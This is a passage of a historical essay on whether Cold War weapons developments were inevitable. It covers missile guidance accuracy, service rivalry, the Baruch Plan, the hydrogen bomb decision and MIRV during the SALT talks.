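| Atlas D | 1959 | 1,600–3,200 m | 1–2% |
| Early Titan | early 1960s | 910 m | 7% |
| Minuteman II | mid-1960s | 610 m | 15% |
| Minuteman III | 1970 | 310 m | 48% |
| Minuteman III, reprogrammed | late 1970s | 180 m | 85% |
| MX | 1986 | about 100 m | over 99% |
| Trident II (submarine-launched) | 1990 | about 100 m | over 99% |

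The Titan and Minuteman accuracies are Deborah Shapley's figures, converted from feet. The others are rounded from published estimates, which vary. The last column shows only the effect of accuracy. The real warheads also differed in yield, and the early Titans carried several megatons.

The table also starts at a low point for accuracy. In 1954 American bomber crews on practice radar runs had a CEP of about 1,400 feet (430 metres) against industrial targets. The first ICBMs had CEPs several times larger, and on Shapley's figures no American ICBM was more accurate than the bombers until Minuteman III. The Air Force gave up accuracy for speed when it moved from bombers to missiles. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that weapons simply get more precise.

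### Progress for whom?

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from a second group of engineers, who were improving the same kinds of instrument for aircraft. Airlines and most military aircraft needed a navigation system that drifted by no more than about a mile per hour of flight. After seven hours over the Atlantic, a crew might be seven miles off, which is close enough to find an airport by radio. Once systems met that standard, customers wanted them to be cheaper, smaller and more reliable.

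These demands led aircraft navigation to adopt a different technology, the laser gyroscope, which detects rotation with light and has no spinning rotor to wear out. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) dates the first working prototype to 1963 and the first clear success of a practical version to 1975, after which Boeing chose it for the 757 and 767 airliners. By the early 1990s, all but one of the big makers of inertial equipment were heavily committed to it.

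Missile designers mostly kept to mechanical gyroscopes and refined them at great expense. The leading advocate of this approach was Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was devoted to extreme accuracy. The laboratory began work in 1957 on a guidance system built around a floating sphere, according to its own timeline on We Hack the Moon (2019). A descendant of that design went into the MX missile nearly thirty years later. The contractor had serious trouble producing this version, nicknamed the "beryllium baby" after the light, stiff metal it contained.

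MacKenzie suggests asking "Best for whom?" whenever somebody calls a technology the best. An airline would have had no use for the missile guidance unit nicknamed the beryllium baby. The laws of physics were the same for missile and airliner designers, so they cannot explain why the first group pursued precision and the second pursued low cost. But the two groups had different jobs, so comparing them doesn't show whether missile designers could have settled for less accuracy, as the US Navy did for about twenty years.

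### The Air Force and the Navy

The Air Force had wanted to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles since before it had missiles of its own, but it did not always choose the most accurate guidance system. Ground stations corrected the course of the first Atlas missiles by radio. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, a 1960 study, compared this method with purely inertial guidance. Radio guidance was accurate, but an enemy could attack the ground stations, and inertial guidance replaced it. An informal network of Air Force officers, known as the "guidance mafia", then worked with Draper's laboratory and other engineers to make inertial guidance as accurate as radio guidance had been, and then more accurate.

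The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran the Polaris submarine missile programme, wanted a reliable missile, on schedule, that could survive at sea and destroy cities in retaliation. Navy officers argued that deterrence required only a modest force of such missiles. This argument suited the weapon they had and distinguished them from the Air Force, their rival for money. Later, when the two services competed less, they agreed that the country needed bombers, ICBMs and submarines together. The Cato Institute (2013) describes the arguments for this "triad" as rationalising forces the services already had.

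Draper's laboratory, famous for its pursuit of accuracy, also designed the guidance for Polaris, a less accurate system for a customer, the Navy, that cared more about other things. Part of the difference was technical, because a submarine is moving and its crew cannot know its position and speed perfectly at launch. But stellar-inertial guidance, in which the missile sights a star during flight and corrects its course, could remedy this.

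According to MacKenzie, the Special Projects Office resisted star-sighting for years. It made the missile more complicated and crossed the boundary between the branches responsible for navigation and guidance. It also risked turning a weapon for retaliation into one that could attack silos, which some Navy planners wanted. The Navy cancelled a star-sighting system for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. It accepted one for the first Trident missile mainly because a longer range would give submarines more ocean to hide in but would have reduced accuracy without star-sighting.

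The purpose changed more openly after 1974, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger promoted limited strikes on military targets. The Pentagon pressed the Navy for better accuracy, and the Navy started a programme to achieve it, which included measuring gravity over the oceans by satellite. The resulting missile, Trident II, can destroy hardened silos.

Planners inside the Navy, a firm that made star-sighting equipment and a defence secretary with a new strategy all helped to overcome the Special Projects Office's resistance to more accurate missiles. A determinist could still argue that the office only delayed the change, since Trident II went to sea in 1990, thirty years after Polaris. But if Schlesinger's successors had been content to threaten cities, the Navy would have had much less reason to pay for greater accuracy.

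Rivalry between the services could also distort war plans. Beauman's *from Inventing Accuracy* (2020) reproduces a passage in which MacKenzie writes that in early 1961 the United States would have aimed 170 nuclear weapons at Moscow, chiefly because no service would give up the city for a less prestigious target. He warns that the story is not well documented.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy

Economists sometimes call a persistent direction of technical improvement a "natural trajectory". MacKenzie objected to the word "natural" because a thrown stone keeps moving without further human effort, while a technology stops improving as soon as people stop working on it. He argued that people kept working on it because they expected the improvement to continue.

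His clearest example comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for instance by a factor of ten every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told him he had used such a forecast to decide that the machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told the designer that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors in parallel to provide the remaining factor of 2.5. Other designers seem to have reasoned in the same way when they judged how fast their competitors' next machines would be, and each new machine then confirmed the forecast.

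The forecast held designers back as well as pushing them on. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay more than $20 million. Designers aimed for the speed they thought they needed to stay competitive rather than the highest speed possible. This helps explain why the improvement was so regular, which a simple race for speed would not. MacKenzie thought Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, worked in a similar way, and one could ask whether the growth of AI models does too.

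Missile accuracy had no such precise schedule, but the people involved expected it to improve. Engineers' predictions of greater accuracy helped them get money, and when those predictions came true, the next ones were easier to believe. MacKenzie also argues that opponents made the improvement easier by staying quiet. They feared that accurate missiles would tempt a government to strike first, but they often felt unable to object because they assumed that the improvement would happen anyway and that arms control could not stop it.

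Their assumption was doubtful. Ground tests cannot reproduce re-entry or the combined vibration and acceleration of a launch, so engineers learn how accurate a missile is by flying it. Bunn and Tsipis report that an American ICBM typically went through 25 to 30 flight tests when it first entered service, and then five to ten a year. Each side can watch many of the other's tests with radar and satellites, so a treaty that allowed only a few flights a year would have been fairly easy to check. It would also have made new guidance systems harder to perfect. *Inventing Accuracy* likewise treats limits on testing as a way to make governments less sure of what their missiles could do. Washington and Moscow might not have signed such a treaty, however.

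Self-fulfilling expectations better explain why an effort continues than why it began or why it succeeds. MacKenzie accepts that many prophecies fail, for both physical and social reasons. In the 1960s, for example, many people expected airliners to go supersonic, and two supersonic types did enter service, but airliners today fly at about the speed they did in 1960. For missile accuracy to keep improving, engineers also had to find ways to improve it, and someone had to want this enough to fund it.

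### Did precise missiles create plans to fight a nuclear war?

*Inventing Accuracy* explains the accuracy of missiles partly by the desire to destroy Soviet forces. Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, had argued the reverse, that more precise weapons from military scientists were moving both superpowers from deterrence towards plans for fighting a nuclear war. MacKenzie quotes Barnaby's line that "the military technological tail wags the political dog" in his own article for *New Left Review*.

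This was a common belief in the peace movement of the early 1980s. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that called for targeting Soviet nuclear forces, and somebody leaked it to the *New York Times*. Many readers had assumed that the United States kept nuclear weapons only to retaliate against cities, so they saw the directive as a new and alarming policy.

MacKenzie answered with a memorandum from 1954, when America had no ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. Captain William Brigham Moore of the US Navy was one of about thirty officers briefed that March at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers. His memorandum, *SAC Briefing 18 MAR 1954* (Moore, 1954), records an "optimum plan" in which 735 bombers would cross the Soviet warning screen from many directions at once and drop 600 to 750 bombs in about two hours.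 Moore wrote that the plan would leave virtually all of Russia "a smoking, radiating ruin".

One current plan covered up to 1,700 aiming points, 409 of them airfields. The first priority was "blunting", which meant destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver a nuclear attack. Speed mattered because, on the briefing's middling assumptions, a surprise Soviet attack would destroy 69 per cent of Strategic Air Command if it came without warning, but only 10 per cent if the command had six hours' warning. An officer asked how the plans fitted with the national policy of never striking the first blow. The commander, General Curtis LeMay, replied that he was not advocating a preventive war, but that a country pushed far enough into a corner would not hesitate to strike first.

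The command also paid little attention to limits set by others. Its planners had gone well beyond the targets assigned by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Nor were they much concerned about how many weapons the Chiefs had allotted them, because they were confident of getting the weapons in a war.

So American plans to destroy Soviet forces, possibly before those forces could attack, came well before precise missiles. Barnaby's claim is therefore wrong as a general account of where such plans came from, but a narrower version holds. A bomb that lands a quarter of a mile away can still destroy bombers parked in the open. Once the Soviet Union began putting missiles in hardened silos in the 1960s, the aim of 1954 became much harder to achieve. Accurate missiles made it feasible again, and without them a later president might have had to give it up. The narrower version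 also fits Shapley's suspicion that Schlesinger's plans for limited strikes partly rationalised what the missiles could already do.

### The next contract

Manufacturers had a simpler reason to want new missiles: they needed work for their production lines. The United States had a small number of large aerospace production lines, each with thousands of workers and its own supporters in Congress. In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth argued that when a line was finishing one big contract, the government tended to give it another, usually for an improved version of what it was already making. He called this the "follow-on imperative". Lockheed built Polaris, then Poseidon, then Trident, and Boeing built three successive versions of Minuteman.

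Such a sequence would look much the same if old missiles wore out and the firm that had built them knew best how to build new ones. More distinctively, Kurth's theory predicts that new orders will arrive when a factory is running out of work, whatever the Soviet Union is doing. He thought the American record of the 1960s fitted this well. But even if he was right, an order for new missiles would keep a factory open whether or not they were more accurate than the old ones, so the follow-on imperative explains the steady supply of new missiles better than it explains what they could do.

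A similar argument is now under way over the Sentinel missile. In 2019 the policy scholar Steve Fetter argued that the Pentagon could save tens of billions of dollars by extending the life of Minuteman III instead, and he revisits the case in *Forced Into the Right Decision* (2026). Supporters of Sentinel have said that it will preserve the industry that makes large solid-fuel rocket motors, a claim that the Federation of American Scientists' *Siloed Thinking* questions. The argument about industry resembles Kurth's, but his theory in its strict form fails here because Boeing, which built Minuteman, dropped out of the competition and Northrop Grumman won the contract.

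Manufacturers, the armed services and politicians also had differing interests. *The Many Lines of Defense* describes American weapons buying as a shifting balance among the firms that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them. The dispute over star-sighting fits that description, since the Navy was internally divided and different firms had different equipment to sell.

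### Innovation from below and from above

Nearly all of this evidence is American. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared the two superpowers in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, drawing on the memoirs of weapons designers, Soviet Academy of Sciences documents and Nikita Khrushchev's taped recollections. According to the bookseller Standaard Boekhandel's summary, he too found that American innovation came "from the bottom", from researchers and military officials, while Soviet innovation came "from the top", when the leadership responded to events abroad.

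If this is right, the action-reaction model fits the Soviet Union better than the United States. American researchers came up with ideas for weapons without needing a Soviet example, although they often used the Soviet threat to win support for them. A Soviet designer with a good idea was unlikely to make progress until a foreign development persuaded the leaders that they needed it. The centralised system could then put enormous resources behind the project. American restraint would therefore have had more effect on new kinds of Soviet weapon than Soviet restraint would have had on American ones.

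Evangelista's pattern has exceptions, since the Soviet Union was the first to test an ICBM and the first to deploy a missile defence, around Moscow. He could answer that Soviet leaders built the ICBM in response to a different foreign weapon, the American bombers based all around them. This is reasonable, but it widens "foreign developments" so far that almost any Soviet weapon would qualify. His pattern also explains where new weapons began better than how many the Soviet Union went on to build. Design bureaus and military industry could influence those numbers once a programme was under way.

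### What physics and rivalry left open

The most serious objection to MacKenzie is that laboratories and services could choose only among things that worked, while facing a dangerous rival. During re-entry, for example, wind and the uneven burning of the nose cone could push the warheads of some early-1980s missiles a hundred metres or more off course, and better gyroscopes would not fix that. MacKenzie agrees that nobody can shape technology at will, and he calls it foolish to deny that the material world helps to determine which patterns of improvement last. But he complains that people who call a pattern natural stop asking why it persists.

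He also thinks a technology can become superior because it succeeded early. An early lead attracts more research and more users, so the technology improves while its rivals stagnate, and afterwards it looks as if it had been the best all along. This warning is useful, but it applies to some cases more than others. Inertial guidance beat radio guidance partly because it had no ground stations for an enemy to bomb, an advantage that owed nothing to its early lead.

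As with MIRV, Soviet weapons helped to justify buying technology that American engineers were already developing. In autumn 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and Bunn and Tsipis describe the resulting fear for the Minuteman force as the main justification for MX and Trident II. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* likewise treats the American build-up of those years as largely a reaction to Soviet modernisation. But the Air Force had been working on MX since the early 1970s, and the Navy had also started its accuracy programme before the Soviet tests.

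The Soviet threat to American missile silos was smaller than it looked. American analysts estimated that half the warheads from the new Soviet missiles would land within about 250 metres of their targets. At that accuracy, if a quarter of the missiles failed, two warheads aimed at each silo would have a 72 per cent chance of destroying it. Soviet flight-test results that became public after the Cold War indicate a distance of 350 to 400 metres, which lowers the chance to between 43 and 51 per cent. Both sides' figures came from peacetime tests, and neither could be sure what would happen if it fired hundreds of missiles at once along untested paths.

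Someone who shares Dafoe's view of scale could say that a close study of laboratories is bound to find people making choices, but that both superpowers still ended up with accurate missiles. They did so by different means. Soviet designers had inherited German methods and had weaker onboard computers, so they relied more on holding the missile to a path calculated before launch, and they favoured gyroscopes that turned on a cushion of gas. Dafoe could accept these differences because they are choices about how to achieve accuracy.

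France and China are harder cases for him, because MacKenzie found that neither pursued this kind of accuracy in the way the superpowers did. Their forces were far too small to disarm the Soviet Union, so they threatened cities instead, and a missile that missed by a kilometre was accurate enough for that. Because of the physics, a government that had decided to destroy silos with missiles had little alternative to making them accurate, but France, China and, for two decades, the US Navy's own missile office had not made that decision.

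## Could the hydrogen bomb or multiple warheads have been stopped?

Engineers made missiles more accurate in small steps, and presidents rarely had to decide on any one of them. By contrast, top American officials considered the hydrogen bomb and missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) while they could still reject them. They also considered a 1946 plan to take atomic weapons away from national governments. In all three cases, well-placed people argued unsuccessfully for stopping.

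The chances of stopping the hydrogen bomb or multiple warheads depended partly on who had to agree. A government can choose not to build a weapon, but it cannot by itself keep its rival from building one.

### International control in 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, did not think inspectors alone could stop a country from secretly making bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished that March, proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The agency would spread the plants among several countries, so that no single state would have them all if the system broke down. Countries could still run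 power stations, on fuel that the agency had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. People believed at the time that this was possible, but it is not. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last of several stages.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the proposal tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also left mining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

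Baruch presented his plan in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know about its research or its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both at the start. The United States went on making bombs during the talks, but it was also sending its soldiers home from Europe. OSTI's *International control*, a Department of Energy history, explains that American officials would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

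Soviet policy was a little more flexible in public than Gromyko's first answer suggests. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin in November for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. But he had been running a crash programme to build a bomb for more than a year, and Holloway thinks he wanted to look reasonable while denying Washington any political gain from its monopoly. On 25 December the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow. A few days later the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

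Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure of international control had more than enough causes. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners, which Stalin would not accept, and could have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants to American bombers. Many American officials were in no hurry to reach an agreement because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Baruch and his advisers supported control only on terms that required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

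The veto mattered less than the public argument about it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both saw that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council's rules were. Baruch had made so much of the issue that he could hardly back down. A different negotiator with the original plan might have had friendlier talks, but that plan also had the United States give up its bombs last and put foreign managers on Soviet soil. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Even a fairer plan would have run into the problem of inspection.

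Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power, or two countries of equal strength with fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia. They also cite a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. This is less far-fetched than the other scenarios, since Stalin was in his late sixties and unwell that autumn, but nobody knows what his successors would have done about the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. That warning is slightly at odds with calling the failure overdetermined. The evidence probably supports only the weaker claim that success was very unlikely.

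A few Americans wanted to impose international control of atomic energy without Soviet consent. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. It did not know where many of the targets were, and it expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in response.

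Technology contributed to the failure in one important way. In 1946 no one could check on Soviet atomic plants without sending people there. But the dispute over who should disarm first came from the rivalry. Nothing in the physics of fission seems to have made international control impossible between states that trusted each other.

### The committee that said no

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for it, as did Senator Brien McMahon. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer.

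The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought, in its report of 30 October, that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area, as the two-thirds rule for blast damage predicts. Once a bomb could ignite its fusion fuel, adding more fuel would increase its energy, up to the largest bomb anyone could deliver.

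All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. But in the same report they asked for more fission bombs, including some for battlefield use, and supported "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission more efficient.

They disagreed about whether an American promise should depend on a Soviet one. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They wrote that if the Soviet Union built one anyway and used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not get far without a test, which others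 would probably detect.

These opinions had shifted over the years. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, turned against it in late 1945, and supported it again from about 1947. In 1949 Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build it if the Soviet Union did. Teller was the most consistent supporter. In 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only delay it by some years. This view is close to technological determinism, though Teller himself then worked very hard to get the bomb built.

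### Truman's seven minutes

The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against the Super. They told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally settle the question. He asked for advice from Lilienthal, Acheson, who was by now secretary of state, and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and America not to, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one.

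On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. By one account he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but that someone should have given him a third, which was to propose that neither country test a thermonuclear bomb. This was a more detailed version of Fermi and Rabi's idea. Bundy found no record that anyone had asked the two physicists to elaborate.

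He blamed secrecy for much of this. The public heard almost nothing about the issue until January, and Truman then hurried to decide before a debate could begin. The advisory committee's members obeyed the secrecy rules and did not lobby, while the bomb's supporters lobbied. Opinions had also hardened. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought exploring the Super was unavoidable, but nine days later he signed a recommendation never to build it.

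The technological imperative explains this decision poorly, because in January 1950 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Later that year, calculations showed that the existing design would probably fail. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, while Los Alamos was preparing a thermonuclear experiment that Washington had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. This design, the "technically sweet" idea that changed Oppenheimer's mind, came about a year after the government had committed itself, out of work that the commitment had helped fund.

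### Could America have waited?

Herbert York, a former Livermore director, argued in his book *The Advisors* and his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. His case depends on what each country tested and when.

| Date | Country | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | "Mike", the first full hydrogen device, far too heavy for an aircraft |
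| November 1952 | United States | 500 kilotons | "King", a very large fission bomb |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | Mostly fission, with a limited amount of fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | "Bravo", a design that could be adapted for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The two Soviet yields are figures that became known later. York knew them only roughly.

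York considered what would have happened if the United States had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had not. American scientists would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and found that it was partly thermonuclear. Washington would then have started its own crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested a full hydrogen bomb in about April 1956. York thought it might have been ready as early as September 1955 because of faster computers and what scientists had learned from boosted bombs.

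In the worst case York considered plausible, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955. It would have led the United States by about five months at most, while a country typically needs years to turn a first test into a large force. York thought it more likely that, without the American example, the Soviet test would have come in 1957 or 1958, after the American one.

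In the meantime the United States would have had King. By the two-thirds rule, the Soviet bomb of 1955 could destroy only about twice the area King could, so two Kings would have done about the same damage. They would have used a lot of scarce enriched uranium, but the American stockpile was far larger than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union also had few bombers that could reach America.

This is a strong argument about military risk. Bundy accepted it on technical grounds, but thought no president could have survived politically if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then seemed to get it first. York also knew how the Soviet programme had turned out, which Truman did not know in 1950. The Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb years before the CIA expected, so it was reasonable to worry about another surprise. Still, York was not relying entirely on hindsight, because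 the committee had told the government in 1949 that its fission bombs would be enough.

It is unclear how much the American tests helped Soviet scientists. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from Mike may well have revealed the central secret, that the fusion fuel burned while strongly compressed. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Soviet designers reached the compression idea only in the spring of 1954. They could have learned from Mike that a much bigger bomb was possible without learning how it worked.

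The same article finds that British scientists did learn the key to the design from debris the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. If so, the British hydrogen bomb of 1957 is weaker evidence that every competent country independently develops the same weapon.

### What Stalin would have done

Sakharov thought that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, from building the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity, and would have exploited it.

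Holloway's research in Soviet sources supports him. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes a group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included Sakharov, working on a hydrogen bomb from 1948, well before Truman's decision. Holloway found nothing on the Soviet side like the American committee's moral argument. But the American work did influence the Soviet work. Klaus Fuchs passed on information about the Super in March 1948, and Moscow ordered more research that June. In February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a one-megaton bomb. American actions could therefore have affected the pace of the Soviet program even if they had little effect on Stalin's aim.

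York and Sakharov disagree less than it appears. York asked whether America would have been safe if it had waited, and in both of his detailed scenarios Stalin goes ahead anyway. Sakharov's evidence counts much more strongly against Oppenheimer and Conant's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. Bundy noted that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for that hope.

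The evidence suggests that the United States could have refused to build the hydrogen bomb for several years without much military danger, but that its refusal could not have stopped other countries from building one.

York thought restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that those two might have agreed to control it. He gave this much less than an even chance. But the leaders' alarm, which Holloway describes, came largely from the tests themselves. Less than two weeks after Bravo, for example, Malenkov warned that a new world war would end civilisation. If nobody had exploded a hydrogen bomb, the leaders might have had less reason to agree.

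Levine (2015), in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*, raises this kind of objection to a different Cold War counterfactual. He doubts that a historian can change one factor in such a complicated contest and assume the rest would stay the same.

### A test ban in 1952

There was one more chance before Mike. In the spring of 1952 the State Department assembled a panel of consultants on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and the wartime science chief Vannevar Bush among its members. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952) shows that Bundy was the panel's secretary and circulated its minutes, so he was not a detached observer when he wrote about these events thirty years later.

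The panel argued for postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and approaching the Soviet Union about an agreement not to test. Neither side could rely on such a weapon without exploding one, and the other side would notice if it did. A test ban would therefore have avoided the inspection problem that had been so damaging in 1946. The ban had to come before the first successful test, because afterwards one side would know its bomb worked and the other would want to catch up.

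Bush took the case for delaying the test to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted officials to forget the idea and destroy any papers on it. No one asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose.

The physicist Hans Bethe asked for the test to be delayed for a different reason. It was scheduled for three days before the presidential election, which he thought was too close. By then, according to Wellerstein's *Weekly document bethe argues against mike test 1952* (2012), Bethe considered the hydrogen bomb inevitable because it seemed workable.

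The United States could have postponed the Mike test on its own and would have lost little by waiting. The device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon, and if York is right, even a delay of years would have been safe. The ban would have needed Soviet consent and a definition of what it covered. The United States had already tested a boosted bomb in 1951, and Soviet scientists had spent four years on the device they tested in 1953. If the ban had covered any use of fusion, Moscow would have had to give up that device. A limit of one megaton would have allowed it, along with King, and still stopped the superbomb.

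Stalin would almost certainly have rejected the offer, if Sakharov understood him correctly. But Stalin died on 5 March 1953, only four months after the Mike test. A short postponement of the test would have left the decision to Eisenhower, who took office in January, and he could have made the offer to a new Soviet leadership that was looking for ways to reduce tension. That leadership conducted its own test in August, so it was hardly eager to give up the bomb. This proposal probably had the best chance of any to stop the hydrogen bomb, but the chance was small.

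### MIRV and the SALT talks

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Five days later Washington and Moscow were due to announce a summit that would open talks on limiting strategic weapons. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night before the announcement, and President Johnson called it off. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 under President Nixon, about fourteen months later than Johnson had intended. The United States continued its tests and installed the first MIRVed Minuteman missiles in their silos in June 1970, while the talks were under way.

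Johnson's officials might not have offered to give up MIRV in 1968 either. But the delay mattered, because a ban on MIRVs depended on stopping the tests. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, but radar could detect a missile releasing several towards separate targets during a test flight. Once a country had tested MIRVs thoroughly, its rival could never be sure that the country had not installed them.

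Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts led the effort to stop MIRV before it was deployed. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a non-binding resolution asking for a mutual suspension of new strategic weapons. The Nixon administration kept MIRV because it wanted the warheads in case the Soviet Union built a large missile defence, and to offset the hundreds of missiles the Soviets were adding. The Soviets had begun testing a cluster of three warheads on their largest missile, the SS-9. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, warned that these warheads could threaten Minuteman silos. CIA analysts correctly doubted that the Soviets could aim them separately.

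That same month the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that would have allowed tests. The American ban would have stopped the Soviet Union from starting tests, while the United States kept what it had learned from nearly two years of its own. Moscow could have caught up under the Soviet ban, but neither side could have checked what the other had put in its silos. Each government rejected the other's offer, and neither pressed its own for long. Raymond Garthoff, who was on the American delegation, later wrote that Washington had not seriously tried for a ban and had asked for inspections knowing that Moscow would refuse.

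An offer in 1968 or early 1969 to stop multiple-warhead tests on both sides, without inspectors, would have been more promising. Soviet leaders would still have had to accept an American head start. They may not have wanted a ban on any terms, since their missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads.

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 removed the main official reason for MIRV by limiting each side to 200 defensive interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to 100. The United States had more than 1,700 strategic missiles, so it could have overwhelmed such a defence with one warhead on each. It still kept adding MIRVs, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s.

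By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles, the successors to the SS-9, most with up to ten warheads. That made about 3,000 warheads, against 1,054 American ICBM silos. MIRV also changed the arithmetic of a first strike. American estimates of Soviet accuracy implied that two warheads aimed at a silo had a 72 per cent chance of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses two missiles to destroy an average of 0.72, and ends up worse off. With ten warheads, one missile can attack five silos and destroy an average of 3.6 missiles. The attacker then gains by going first, and the defender has a reason to launch before the warheads arrive.

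On those estimates, about 300 American silos would have survived an attack that aimed two warheads at each. Soviet missiles were later found to have been less accurate, and at that lower accuracy, which became known after the Cold War, between about 520 and 600 silos would have survived. The American submarines at sea would also have survived in either case, so the Soviet Union could not have escaped retaliation. But the fear for the silos came from multiple warheads, which the United States had introduced first. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

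The United States could have given up MIRVs on its own, at least after 1972, without losing its ability to retaliate. That would not have protected its silos, because the Soviet Union was already developing MIRVs and might well have deployed them anyway. Protecting them would have required a joint ban on MIRV tests, probably agreed before the American tests had gone far. In 2014 the US Air Force finished reducing its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, although Russia still had several on many of its own missiles.

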